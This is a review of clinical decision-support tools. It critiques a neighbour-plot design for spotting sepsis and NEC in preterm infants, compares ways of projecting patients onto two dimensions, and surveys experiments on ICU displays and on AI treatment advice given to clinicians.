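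Showing each infant as a dot meets the objection that similar-case views overload clinicians. A table of ten infants with four static features, one vital-sign feature and a diagnosis each would have 60 entries, whereas each plot has ten dots. The design also addresses a question that clinicians in Toronto had raised about what makes a patient similar, by restricting similarity to features that neonatologists already use to judge it. Both axes of the plot have a medical meaning, while some other systems for showing similar cases project many features onto a plane whose axes may have none.

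Some evidence suggests that clinicians like simple displays of this kind. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* followed, over 18 months, the development of a tool that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. Clinicians trusted the tool when they could check its predictions against their own assessments, and a simple graph helped them do so. That graph differed from the plot in this design, though, and clinicians can trust a tool without being able to tell when it is wrong.

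Güzey and colleagues did not measure cognitive load, so the reduction from 60 entries to ten dots shows only that clinicians have fewer items to look at. To read the plot, a clinician still has to know what cross-correlation is, remember that a high value is bad, give the nearest dots the most weight, and then repeat the process for the other feature. The two plots may also disagree, and the paper gives no rule for that case.

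### Three infants

The team picked three infants at random from the dataset and compared the classifiers' outputs, the plots and the true diagnoses.

One was a healthy infant whom both classifiers labelled ill. This is the most important case, because agreement between two models would probably persuade many doctors to start antibiotics. In the plots, the infant's readings looked like those of its healthy neighbours, and the team concluded that it was healthy. A clinician who reached the same conclusion could contest the result by explaining that these readings are normal for an infant this immature.

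Both classifiers correctly identified another infant as ill, and the plots served to justify that result. In the remaining case, the random forest classified a healthy infant as healthy, while the support vector machine classified the same infant as ill. The plots supported the random forest's result. A hospital would normally run only one model, but a clinician whose judgement conflicts with a model's is in much the same position.

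The readings from the plots were right for all three infants, but someone guessing would have a one-in-eight chance of the same result. Güzey and colleagues describe this as a technical proof of concept, and it is hard to claim more. They read the plots themselves and do not report hiding the true diagnoses from whoever drew the lines. No other clinician saw the plots.

Drawing the line by hand makes the problem worse because a person can find a pattern that isn't there. Suppose five of the ten neighbours are ill, five are healthy, and the feature on the vertical axis is unrelated to illness. A person who puts the line wherever it fits best will still get at least seven of the ten neighbours on the correct side 48% of the time, and at least eight 18% of the time. The features in this study are related to illness, and Kausch and colleagues found that a higher cross-correlation went with a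 higher risk of both sepsis and NEC over the next 24 hours. But ten dots are too few to show where the boundary lies for a particular kind of infant.

None of the three cases was a missed infection, the more dangerous error, because the classifiers recognised all seven ill infants in the test set. Some infants in early sepsis will have readings on the healthy side of the line, and a clinician who trusts the plot could dismiss a correct alarm. That risk was not tested either. A tool for contesting a model has to be judged by the correct alarms it leads people to reject as well as the false ones.

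The team could have estimated both without recruiting clinicians. They could have fixed a rule for placing the line, applied it to each of the 48 infants using a plot drawn from the other 47, and counted how often the result was right when the classifier was wrong, and the reverse. They chose not to report such numbers because the results depend heavily on the dataset. That is true, but the plots depend on the same dataset, and three examples depend on it even more.

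### Where the neighbours came from

Güzey and colleagues took the neighbours from "our dataset", but do not specify whether that means the training infants, the test infants or both. They also do not specify which set the three cases came from. A random forest usually classifies nearly all of its training cases correctly, so the healthy infant whom both models classified as ill was probably in the test set.

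Using training infants as neighbours would not be a serious flaw. In a hospital, the neighbours would have to be past patients with known diagnoses, and the model would probably have learned from the same patients. The plot also shows the neighbours' real diagnoses instead of the model's predictions. But the check would not be fully independent, because any misdiagnoses among the training infants would affect both the model and the plot.

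Eight of the 24 ill infants had negative blood cultures, so their diagnosis of sepsis depended on clinical signs and blood markers. The plot still shows them as violet dots, like the infants with confirmed infections. A third colour would show clinicians which diagnoses were less certain, but would make the plot slightly more complex.

It would matter more if the three cases themselves came from the training data, because a model is usually more accurate on infants it was trained on. Anyone repeating the method also has to exclude the infant in question from the search. An example in van der Loo's manual shows that a record compared with its own dataset comes back as its own nearest match, at distance 0.

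### What a single distance leaves out

A distance shows how different two infants are but not in what way. An infant who differs from the current one only in sex is 0.143 away. So is an infant of the same sex, weight and postnatal age who was born four weeks earlier in gestation. Both would appear at the same place on the plot's horizontal axis, although the second infant's nervous system is far less mature.

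The formula also ignores the direction of each difference. An infant born at 28 weeks who is now 14 days old has a postmenstrual age of 30 weeks. A neighbour born at 27 weeks who is 21 days old also has a postmenstrual age of 30 weeks, while another born at 27 weeks who is 7 days old has one of 28 weeks. If weight and sex match, both neighbours are 0.091 away from the infant, but evidence from Joshi and colleagues and Sugino and colleagues suggests that the neighbour with the same postmenstrual age is the better comparison. Replacing postnatal age with postmenstrual age would fix this problem without new data.

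Gower's distance can also count the same information more than once because, as Grane and Scielzo point out in *On generalized Gower distance for mixed-type data*, it ignores correlations between features. More premature infants tend to be lighter (the correlation between gestational age and birth weight was 0.68 in the Joshi team's data), so a difference in maturity between two infants can count twice, once through each feature. Extreme values also cause trouble because they set the range. If the dataset had included one infant aged 76 days, the range of postnatal age would have doubled from 36 to 72 days, and every difference in age would have counted half as much.

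A display could solve several of these problems by showing a neighbour's age, weight and sex when a clinician points at the dot. Güzey and colleagues seem to have had a similar idea, since they write that clinicians should have access to similar patients' details and how their illness developed. This would bring back some of the cognitive load that the single number removes, but only for clinicians who want the extra detail.

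### Who chose the weights

The team set the weights themselves rather than estimating them from data, and they did not test other values. They gave maturity twice the weight of sex because immaturity has a stronger effect on illness. Gower warned in 1971 that it is easy to put weights into the formula but that deciding on a rational set "is more difficult".

Sex probably influences the choice of neighbours about as much as gestational age does, even though it has half the weight. With 25 girls and 23 boys, about 51% of all possible pairs differ in sex, and each of these pairs gets the full difference of 1. Gestational age contributes as much on average if infants differ by an average of about two weeks, which is roughly what one would expect in a group that spans only eight weeks. This seems like too much influence for sex, given how weak the evidence for its effect is.

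The weights can also change which infant counts as more similar. The same-sex infant in the table above, who differs by a week of gestation, 127.5 grams and nine days, is 0.136 away. An infant of the other sex who is otherwise identical is 0.143 away, so ranks as slightly less similar. If the weights were 3, 3, 3 and 1, the distances would be 0.143 and 0.100, and the order would reverse. Clinicians looking at the plot could not tell that other, equally reasonable weights would have shown them different infants.

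This matters for contestability because the distance behind the plot is itself a small model with its own assumptions. Clinicians can at least understand those assumptions, since they fit in one sentence. If clinicians could change the weights, they could also contest the distance, but few would have time during a shift, and some might keep adjusting the weights until the plot matched their opinion.

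### From matched groups to a real unit

Half of the infants in the study were ill, a far higher share than in a real unit on any given day. Kausch and colleagues put the baseline risk of a sepsis diagnosis at 0.25% in any 24 hours. At that rate, 25 of every 10,000 infant-days would come just before a diagnosis. Suppose the random forest caught all 25 and also flagged two in seven of the rest, as it did with the healthy infants in the test set. It would raise about 2,850 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. A 20-bed unit would get nearly six false alarms a day.

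The estimate of the false-alarm rate is rough because it comes from only seven healthy infants. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 71%. Even if only 4% of healthy infants set off an alarm, about 94% of the alarms would be false. Including NEC would add some true cases, but most alarms would still be false.

With so many false alarms, a quick way to reject them would be very useful. Checking six pairs of plots a day might take a doctor a few minutes, which is worthwhile if it spares even one infant a course of antibiotics. However, doctors with alert fatigue may reject alarms without looking at the plots and miss the rare infant who is really ill. A model that raised fewer false alarms would help more than a better explanation.

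Matching also affects what the plots look like. The team chose healthy infants who resembled the ill ones, so most infants had neighbours of both colours. In an unselected collection of infant-days with the same 0.25% risk, only about one plot in 40 would contain an ill neighbour. To get plots that usually show both colours, a hospital would have to add ill infants to the collection on purpose, as the team did. Clinicians could then easily mistake the share of violet dots for the risk of illness, but six violet dots out of ten would not mean a 60% chance. The plot shows where the boundary between ill and healthy readings lies, but not how common illness is.

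The matching was also incomplete. The team aimed to balance the sexes, but 14 of the 24 ill infants were boys, compared with 9 of the 24 healthy ones. Since the distance favours neighbours of the same sex, a boy's plot will tend to contain more violet dots than a girl's because of who was in the sample.

A more serious gap is that the ill infants were born at 24 to 32 weeks but the healthy ones at 27 to 31, so the most premature infants had no healthy neighbours of the same gestational age. An infant born at 25 weeks would be compared with more mature healthy infants, whose vital signs are steadier, and could look ill just because it was immature. The design is meant to prevent this confusion, and infants born this early are at high risk of both illnesses.

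Timing is another obstacle, because the recordings of ill infants come from the day of diagnosis. Each daily value averages one hour in the morning and one in the afternoon, so for an infant diagnosed at noon, half of the data would come from after the diagnosis. The study therefore shows that the classifiers can recognise an illness that clinicians have already found, which does not meet Güzey and colleagues' own standard of novelty. Earlier warning is possible for some infants. In the study by Kausch and colleagues, the average score had clearly risen 11 hours before the diagnosis of NEC that needed surgery, but only one hour before the diagnosis of NEC that did not.

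### Follow-up

As of December 2026, there seems to be no journal version of the study and no published test of the plots with clinicians who did not help design them. The closest related work is a thesis in Turkish, *Prematüre yenidoğanlarda makina öğrenmesi tabanlı geç başlangıçlı sepsis ve nekrotizan enterokolit tanı*, on the explainability and contestability of models for the same two illnesses. It uses the same kinds of data and appears to come from the same project. Its abstract predicts that the approach will lead to wider use of such models and greater clinical reliability, but does not report any use in a hospital.

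Other groups have trained models for the two illnesses on far more infants. *Clinical Decision Support for Improved Neonatal Care* (2024) used monitoring data from 865 infants at Antwerp University Hospital, all born before 32 weeks. A model trained on that many infants is likely to make fewer avoidable mistakes than one trained on 34. It would be a harder and fairer test for the plot, because a weak model's errors are relatively easy to catch.

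The data for such a test are now public. Mesner, Lake and colleagues (2026), in *Vital signs, demographics, and clinical events for low-birth-weight infants from four intensive*, describe PreMo, a dataset with heart rate and blood oxygen for 3,829 infants who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth. It also includes gestational age, sex, the infant's age at each reading and blood culture results. The listed fields include birth weight but not later weights, so researchers would have to replace or drop one of the four matching features. They could draw the neighbours from one hospital and the test cases from the other three, and place the boundary by a fixed rule. They could then count the false alarms and missed infections that the plot exposes, and the correct alarms it would lead a clinician to dismiss. The dataset is also large enough to include healthy infants born at 24 to 26 weeks, whom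 the original study lacked.

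## Technical comparisons: what a two-dimensional view of patients keeps and loses

The plot for preterm infants shows only distances from one infant, so every dot can sit at exactly the right distance. A view that also shows how the other patients relate to one another is harder to draw, because it has to fit dozens of features per patient into two dimensions.

### Four ways to place patients on a plane

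The simplest two-dimensional view plots patients on two measurements, or on two risks, as the CoMET display does. Each position has a plain meaning, and the distance between two patients along either axis is the true difference in that measurement or risk. The plot leaves out all other information about them. If the axes are heart rate and blood pressure, a patient in septic shock and a patient who is bleeding can land on the same spot, although they need different treatment.

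Each axis in principal component analysis (PCA) is a weighted sum of all the features. Patients vary most along the first axis, and the second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. The earliest PCA plot that de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) identified for their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, dates from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles. One axis of that plot can be read as size. An axis that mixes lactate, heart rate and platelets is harder to name, although a clinician could look up the weights. Projecting the data onto two axes can shorten the distance between two patients but never lengthen it. Patients who are far apart on the plot therefore differ in the full data, but those who are close together may also differ.

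Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from a table of distances between all pairs of patients and arranges the patients as dots on a plane so that the distances between dots match the table as closely as possible. The table can hold any kind of distance, including Gower's. The axes have no meaning, because rotating the plot by 90 degrees would fit the table equally well. Every plotted distance is a compromise, so the broad layout is more reliable than the distance between any two patients.

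Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each patient's nearest neighbours nearby. For each patient, t-SNE converts distances into weights that are high for close neighbours and almost zero for everyone else. It then arranges the dots so that weights computed from their positions on the plane match the original ones. Because distant patients have almost no weight, placing them moderately far away or on the other side of the plot makes little difference to the fit. UMAP is broadly similar. Again, the axes have no meaning. A dot's closest neighbours are usually informative, but the distance between two clusters is not.

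PCA also has a practical advantage in a hospital because it produces a formula that software can use to place a new patient on the map without moving the others. In their standard forms, MDS and t-SNE produce only positions, so adding a patient requires either an approximation or a new map. A new map can rearrange the patients whose positions staff have learned.

### Why some distances have to be wrong

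Three patients who are equally different from one another can be plotted on a plane as the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth patient at the same distance from all three would have to sit above the triangle, so a flat plot of all four must distort some distances. If every true distance is 1, the best-fitting square has sides of 0.854 and diagonals of 1.207, so the sides are about 15% too short and the diagonals 21% too long. Each patient therefore appears to have two fairly similar neighbours and one much less similar, even though all four are equally different.

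A common measure of this error is stress:

stress = √[ Σ(*d*ᵢⱼ − *D*ᵢⱼ)² / Σ*D*ᵢⱼ² ],

where *D*ᵢⱼ is the true distance between patients *i* and *j*, *d*ᵢⱼ is their distance on the plot, and the sums cover all pairs. A perfect plot has a stress of 0. The square has a stress of 0.17. Putting one patient in the middle of a triangle formed by the other three gives 0.26 at best, and would wrongly suggest that this patient is typical.

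Larger groups can need more dimensions, and ten patients who are all equally different from one another need nine. Real patients rarely differ so evenly. De Bodt and colleagues point out that data with many features often vary along far fewer dimensions, because the features are related. For example, a patient with failing kidneys tends to have high creatinine, high urea and low urine output, and one axis can represent all three fairly well.

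*"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized* (2024) warns that stress also depends on the size of the plot. If the square above is drawn twice as large, its stress rises from 0.17 to 1.00, although the pattern of dots is the same. The scale of a t-SNE plot is largely arbitrary, so a developer has to rescale both a t-SNE plot and an MDS plot before comparing their stress. Otherwise, the developer may pick the wrong method.

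### Clusters that are not there

*How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) lists four kinds of distortion: stretching, compression, gluing and tearing. Gluing and tearing matter most for a similar-case view. Gluing puts unlike patients side by side, so a clinician compares the new patient with the wrong people. Tearing separates similar patients, so the clinician misses relevant cases.

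The same paper notes that t-SNE can show clusters that do not exist. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) traces severe distortions in t-SNE and UMAP to discontinuities in the map, which PCA does not have. Near a discontinuity, a slightly different blood result could move a patient's dot to another part of the plot. A doctor who saw this on a round would reasonably conclude that something important had changed.

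Crowding is misleading too. According to *Sailing in high-dimensional spaces* (2024), t-SNE and UMAP can draw two clusters of vastly different sizes at the same size, so a tight group of dots does not mean that the patients in it are especially alike. *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP drastically separated some pairs of images that were truly close, in tests on handwritten digits and clothing. These tests did not use patient data, but there is no apparent reason to expect ICU data to avoid the same problem.

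These errors affect some points more than others. *FADEx* (2026) computes a distortion score for each point. The true neighbours of a high-distortion point were scattered across the plot, while those of a low-distortion point stayed together. A hospital display could use such a score to fade points whose surroundings are unreliable. The warning would be useful, but it would give clinicians one more thing to interpret.

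Researchers disagree about whether to use these plots. In their review, de Bodt and colleagues report that critics have compared the plots to reading tea leaves, but they consider them valuable for exploration, provided that researchers test what they find by other means. This is a good defence in biology, where a false cluster may waste a few weeks of laboratory work, but it is weaker at the bedside, where a doctor may have no time to test a false cluster before acting on it.

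### A display that explains why cases are alike

Specialists who meet in hospitals to choose cancer treatments are also short of time. They have three minutes per patient, according to Lamy's slides, *Intelligence artificielle explicable pour le cancer du sein* (2020). The slides describe a system that Lamy, Sekar and colleagues had published in *Explainable artificial intelligence for breast cancer* (2019). It retrieves past patients who resemble the new one and shows them in two linked displays, because nobody could read even five full cancer records in that time.

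The first display is a scatterplot made with a modified form of MDS. The new patient is at the centre, and each past patient is at the correct distance from the centre. The software adjusts only the angles, to fit the distances among the past patients as well as possible. In the example of four equally unlike patients, the three distances from the new patient would be exact, but two of the distances among the past patients would be about 28% too short and the third 35% too long. This trade-off is sensible because the decision concerns the new patient.

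Lamy objects that a scatterplot alone does not explain how patients are similar. The second display, called rainbow boxes, shows what they have in common. Each patient has a column, and each shared characteristic, such as being over 60, has a box that spans the columns of the patients who have it. A box is taller if the characteristic is more informative about treatment. Its colour blends the colours of the treatments those patients received, and it is grey if the new patient lacks the characteristic. The clinician looks for the dominant colour but can ignore a box that seems medically irrelevant, which gives them a way to contest the output that a distance alone does not.

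Lamy and colleagues turned the colour rule into an algorithm, tested it on three public datasets of 286 to 830 patients, and found it about as accurate as standard nearest-neighbour methods. The task was to predict whether a growth was malignant or whether a cancer returned, so the test does not show that the system picks good treatments. The algorithm also applies the rule without error, which a tired specialist might not do.

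Eleven clinicians gave the approach an average usefulness rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. They found it most useful for complex patients for whom guidelines give no clear answer. They also noticed that some of the "similar" patients were quite unlike the new one, because the database had too few cases.

### Predicting death from similar patients

A similar-case view relies on the assumption that similar patients help predict what will happen to the current one. Lee, Maslove and Dubin (2015), in *Personalized Mortality Prediction Driven by Electronic Medical Data*, provided early evidence for this from 17,152 adult ICU admissions in Boston. They represented each patient's first day as a list of numbers, or an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature. They measured the similarity of two patients by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which ranges from 1 for the same direction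 to −1 for opposite directions. For each patient, they trained a new model on only the most similar other patients to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital.

Logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weighted features, had an AUROC of 0.830 when trained on the 6,000 most similar patients and 0.810 when trained on all available patients. The gain was statistically significant but small. The 6,000 made up nearly 40% of the available patients, so selecting "similar" patients mostly meant excluding the very dissimilar ones.

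In a much simpler method, closer to what a clinician does with a plot, Lee and colleagues took the share of deaths among the nearest patients as the prediction. This gave an AUROC of 0.759 with ten patients, 0.797 with 100 and 0.779 with 500. Ten neighbours, the number in the preterm infant plots, are therefore enough to rank patients fairly well but not to estimate a risk. If six of ten similar patients survived, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from 26% to 88%, compared with 45% to 74% if 30 of 50 survived. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* describes a spine surgery tool that uses 50 similar cases, a number its developers chose after surgeons and computer scientists had discussed this trade-off.

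Lee (2017), in *Patient-Specific Predictive Modeling Using Random Forests*, repeated the experiment on the same admissions with a stronger model, a random forest. Its AUROC was 0.839 whether it was trained on selected patients or all of them. Selection probably made no difference because each tree in the forest already splits patients into small groups with similar features. Logistic regression applies the same weights to everyone and benefits more from training on a narrower group.

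The newest results also show little gain on real patients. *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity* (Kim and Dubin, 2026) gives more weight to features that predict the outcome and ignores the rest. This helped a great deal in simulated data, where half of the 20 features were irrelevant. On real ICU stays from an American database, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) only from 0.456 to 0.465, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. PR-AUC roughly averages the positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity, so a random ranking scores about the event rate, which was 0.11 here.

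In one of their simulations, the new measure raised PR-AUC from 0.633 to 0.776 but nearly doubled the average error in the predicted probabilities, from 0.029 to 0.057. A tool can therefore rank patients better but give less accurate percentages. This matters for design because a clinician who reads "30% risk" on a screen is relying on the percentage.

Recent ICU research also uses data about neighbours as input to a larger model. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *NECA*, used the first six hours of 4,000 ICU records to find 100 similar patients for each new patient. They calculated the fraction of these similar patients who went on to have a given problem within 6, 12, 24 and 42 hours, and added the four fractions to the model's inputs. For neurological problems, the average PR-AUC of seven kinds of model rose from 0.461 to 0.557. For kidney, metabolic and inflammatory problems, it rose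 by between 0.02 and 0.04.

However, the search for neighbours used 27 indicators, including some that several of the original models never received. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from the neighbours' outcomes. Predictions based on the neighbours alone were poor. Their PR-AUC for neurological problems was 0.333, compared with about 0.25 for a random ranking, so patients who look similar in their first six hours evidently often have different outcomes.

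### Alike in what way

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the neighbours, again for neurological problems:

| Basis for choosing neighbours | Average PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.446 |
| Age and sex | 0.338 |
| A few features selected for the problem | 0.385 |
| Vital signs | 0.416 |
| Laboratory values and organ status | 0.534 |
| 27 indicators, mostly of abnormal findings | 0.550 |

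Neighbours of the same age and sex gave worse results than random ones. They should have made no difference, so part of the drop may come from how the team trained the models. The result still seems to count against designs that match patients on static features, including the preterm design. But that design matches on age to learn what is normal for an infant, not to forecast an adult's next organ failure.

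Even simple measures can give different answers about which patients are most similar. In Kim and Dubin's example, three patients have the features (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 2). The first and third share two of three values, so many people would call them the most alike, but cosine similarity is higher for the first and second (0.894) than for the first and third (0.745). Kim and Dubin present this as a flaw of the cosine, but ordinary straight-line distance, which is as reasonable as counting shared values, also puts the second patient closer to the first.

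Medically similar patients can also differ in risk. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that sepsis and septic shock are closely related but differ substantially in mortality. Matching patients on exact overlap in their two most recent visits predicted death and readmission better than matching on a learned summary of their whole history. *VISTA Architect* (2026), a system for cancer meetings, scores three facets of similarity separately before combining them. Showing the separate scores would let a specialist see that a past patient had the same tumour but much worse general health.

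Matching patients on their course over time could help distinguish those who start out alike and then diverge. *Sequential Data–Based Patient Similarity Framework for Patient Outcome Prediction* compares sequences of events by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one patient's sequence into another's, and compares laboratory results as curves. The drawback in an ICU is that many decisions are still open on the first morning, when there is little of the patient's course to match.

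The patients who most need a good comparison may also be the hardest to match. In *STREAM*, a model that groups ICU patients' physiology into common states, patients who spent less than 10% of their time within any state's boundaries had an ICU mortality of 33.5%, compared with 3.2% for those who stayed within the boundaries at least 90% of the time. Software can always return the ten nearest patients, but for someone this unusual even the nearest may be very different, so a display should show the distance as well as the ranking. Importing cases from other hospitals would enlarge the pool, but the STREAM team had to correct for systematic differences in measurement before applying the model to a second database.

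Past outcomes also reflect past treatment. If doctors usually withdrew life support from patients with a certain pattern of brain injury, nearly all of those patients died, and a new patient with the same pattern will appear on the plot surrounded by patients who died. The plot cannot show how many would have survived with continued treatment. Lamy lists a related limitation of the breast cancer system, which recommends what doctors prescribed in the past with no guarantee that it was best. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* likewise recognises that showing the most common past action in its sepsis display could act as a recommendation, so clinicians could mistake common practice for evidence that a treatment works.

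### From a better map to a better decision

Stress and AUROC are both calculated without clinicians. A plot with low stress can still mislead a doctor who reads meaning into its axes, and a badly distorted plot might do no harm if she uses it only to find three old cases and then opens their records. A gain of 0.02 in AUROC also doesn't show whether anyone would have treated a patient differently.

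Levy-Fix, Kuperman and Elhadad (2019), in *Machine Learning and Visualization in Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 244 papers and found that few of the systems that combined machine learning with visual summaries of patient data had been evaluated for clinical usefulness. Technical tests are still worth doing first, because they take little effort and can rule out maps that separate patients who are similar in the full data. But they don't measure how much effort a clinician needs to read a map, which requires timing clinicians on cases with known answers.

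## Experiments with clinicians: displays, advice and explanations

Researchers can measure how much a display helps by giving clinicians comparable cases on different displays. In a crossover experiment, every clinician uses both displays in a random order, so differences in clinicians' speed or experience do not bias the comparison. Other experiments add advice from a model and record whether the clinician's decision changes.

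### Displays that leave out most of the record

AWARE (Ambient Warning and Response Evaluation) is a display that clinicians designed to sit on top of an ICU's electronic health record. It groups a patient's data by organ system. The box for each system turns yellow if a value is out of range and red if it is far out of range.

The first experiment, published in 2011, used an early version of AWARE from the Mayo Clinic. Twenty critical care doctors searched the records of ICU patients said to be bleeding and answered a set of questions about them. Each doctor reviewed four patients with the standard record and four with the new display. These are the median results:

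| | Standard record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Data points per patient | 1,008 | 102 |
| Time for the first patient | 145 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Time for the fourth patient | 112 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Errors per doctor | 2 | 0.5 |
| NASA-TLX score | 58 | 38.8 |

The new display saved about a minute per patient, and the doctors made fewer errors with it. This is good evidence that the screen itself accounts for part of an intensivist's workload. It is weaker evidence that the volume of data adds to the workload, because the new display both left out nine-tenths of the data and rearranged the rest. The doctors' low error rate suggests that the display contained most of the data needed to answer the questions. On a real unit, a doctor will sometimes need one of the 900 omitted items, and the experiment did not measure the effect of not having it.

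AWARE also saved time in working ICUs. *The implementation of clinician designed, human-centered electronic medical record viewer* (2015) reports a pilot trial in four ICUs, where observers timed staff as they gathered data before the morning round. After the units introduced AWARE, the median time fell from 12 minutes per patient to 9, a saving of a quarter, compared with nearly half in the laboratory. Staff also found the work less mentally demanding.

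*Integration of an Intensive Care Unit Visualization Dashboard (i-Dashboard)* (2022) reports a larger time saving in a trial on real multidisciplinary rounds, where the dashboard cut data gathering from 10.4 to 4.6 minutes per patient. Teams using the ordinary record misreported 163 of the 505 laboratory results that the researchers checked, compared with 1 of 577 with the dashboard. However, 155 of the 163 were omissions and only eight were other errors, and leaving out an unimportant result can be a sensible way to save time.

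Herasevich, Pinevich and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic later applied the method of the 2011 experiment to a display of a whole unit. In *Evaluation of Digital Health Strategy to Support Clinician-Led Critically Ill Patient Population* (2023), they had 20 clinicians find the patients with failing organs in units of 7 to 10 beds, then answer questions about individual patients, such as whether one was ready for a breathing trial. The clinicians used either the ordinary record alone or the record together with the new display.

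With the viewer, clinicians assessed a whole unit in about three minutes instead of nine, and their NASA-TLX scores were 22.6 points lower. Assessing four individual patients took 44 seconds longer on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The viewer therefore helped with triage, the same task for which clinicians in interviews found single scores most useful. An ordinary record opens one patient at a time, so clinicians comparing several patients have to remember what they read about the others.

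The experiment did not settle whether the viewer affects errors. The odds of making more errors were 0.68 times as high with the viewer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 1.30. The paper's abstract gives a p value of 0.078 for this result, but its table gives 0.280, which fits the interval much better. Ten clinicians rated the viewer's usability as excellent, and five rated it as poor or awful.

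A larger experiment could help separate the effect of showing less data from the effect of arranging it better. *Investigating Information Visualization to Combat Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* (Khairat, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a crossover trial of AWARE with a planned 120 ICU clinicians at four American medical centres. The researchers built the same four patient cases, with the same data points, in AWARE and in each hospital's own record. They record answers, time and mouse clicks, and use changes in pupil size as a sign of cognitive fatigue.

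By September 2025, the researchers had completed 113 sessions and expected to begin publishing late that year, but no results seem to have appeared as of December 2026. The comparison will probably disadvantage AWARE, because clinicians use their hospital's record every week and see AWARE only in a brief demonstration.

### The same data in a clearer layout

ClinicalVis puts a patient's last 24 hours on one screen, with vital signs as line charts and laboratory results as small trend lines, all on a shared timeline. In *ClinicalVis*, Ghassemi, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) compared this display with an imitation of a commercial record that contained the same information.

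Fourteen clinicians acted as a doctor monitoring two hospitals remotely. They reviewed 16 real patients, eight with each display. For each patient, they had two minutes, with extensions on request, to decide whether staff should prepare a vasopressor, a ventilator, both or neither for the next 12 hours.

| | Ordinary layout | ClinicalVis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the patient needed a vasopressor | 50% | 69% |
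| Correct when the patient needed a ventilator | 56% | 63% |
| Correct when the patient needed neither | 72% | 68% |
| All vasopressor decisions correct | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| All ventilator decisions correct | 55.4% | 58.9% |
| Average time per patient | 87.1 seconds | 85.9 seconds |

Overall accuracy and speed barely changed, and neither difference was statistically significant. Even with the better display, the ventilator decisions were only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would get half of these yes-or-no decisions right. Clinicians using ClinicalVis recognised more of the patients who needed treatment but also prepared for it more often when it was unnecessary, which looks more like greater caution than better judgement.

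The participants' confidence rose significantly, from 1.06 to 1.18 on a scale from −2 to 2. A clinician who is more confident but hardly more accurate may be less willing to look again or ask a colleague. However, the participants said they spent their time with ClinicalVis checking a decision and their time with the ordinary layout looking for numbers, a difference that the average time per patient cannot show.

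Workload scores on all six NASA-TLX scales favoured ClinicalVis, but only the differences in discouragement and effort met the lenient significance threshold that Ghassemi and colleagues had chosen (p < 0.10). The difference in mental demand, the scale closest to cognitive load, did not. Six of the 14 clinicians spent less than four hours a week in an ICU, so the results may not apply to people who read ICU data every day.

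The difference from the 2011 experiment probably has more to do with the tasks than with the quality of the displays. The doctors in that experiment had to find facts that were in the record, and a good display reduces extraneous load by making facts easier to find. The ClinicalVis participants had to predict the next 12 hours, which may have required information that was not in the data and that no display could supply.

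### Letting software choose what to show

AWARE's designers decided in advance which data matter. In the Learning EMR project in Pittsburgh, researchers instead trained models on the data that ICU doctors had looked up for past patients, so that the software could highlight what a doctor would probably want to see for the current patient. The models reached AUROCs of up to 0.92. This figure measures how well they predict what doctors look for, which may differ from what doctors need. If most doctors overlook a useful test result, a model trained on their habits will not highlight it.

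The researchers drew several designs on paper. One marked the important data in place, another used marks that soon faded, and others put the important data in a separate panel or showed where to find them on a small map. Five ICU doctors discussed the designs in a focus group in 2018. They liked the idea but worried that colleagues would rely on the highlights and miss something, so they wanted all other data to stay within easy reach. Keeping the other data available is safer than leaving them out but saves less space. The focus group could not show whether highlighting makes doctors faster or causes them to miss things. Testing that would require a working version and cases with known answers.

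AWARE copies values from the record, so it may omit a result but should not alter one. Language models can shorten the record further by summarizing it, but the new sentences they write may include a diagnosis that the patient never had. A doctor who reads a summary to save time is unlikely to check it against 1,000 entries.

*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for judging such tools, validated by multinational consensus. Consensus can establish what evaluators should look at, but not how clinicians perform with a particular summary. The 2011 experiment offers a simple way to measure that performance. Researchers could give doctors the same questions with either the record or a summary, plant errors in some summaries, and count how many of those errors appear in the doctors' answers.

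### Advice about doses

Advice is more demanding than a display because the clinician has to decide whether to follow it. Several experiments have used sepsis treatment as the test case, since doctors often disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 ICU doctors to prescribe both treatments for 16 patients each. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For others, they also saw the doses that other doctors had prescribed, a dose recommended by AI, or the AI's dose with a simple explanation of which patient features had most influenced it.

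The AI's recommendation significantly shifted the doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase the shift. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations affected their prescriptions. This weakens the interview evidence, because a clinician who sincerely asks for an explanation may prescribe the same dose without it.

An explanation could still be valuable if it made doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, even though an average might hide this because the two effects could cancel out. To detect it, an experiment has to include advice known to be wrong.

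Doctors may also accept only part of a recommendation. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, observed 24 ICU clinicians making decisions on real sepsis cases with the help of treatment recommendations. Some ignored the advice and some trusted it, but clinicians often followed one part and rejected or delayed another, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "negotiation". For example, a doctor might give the recommended fluid but wait an hour before starting the vasopressor. A study that counted only complete agreement would miss the effect of the advice on such a decision.

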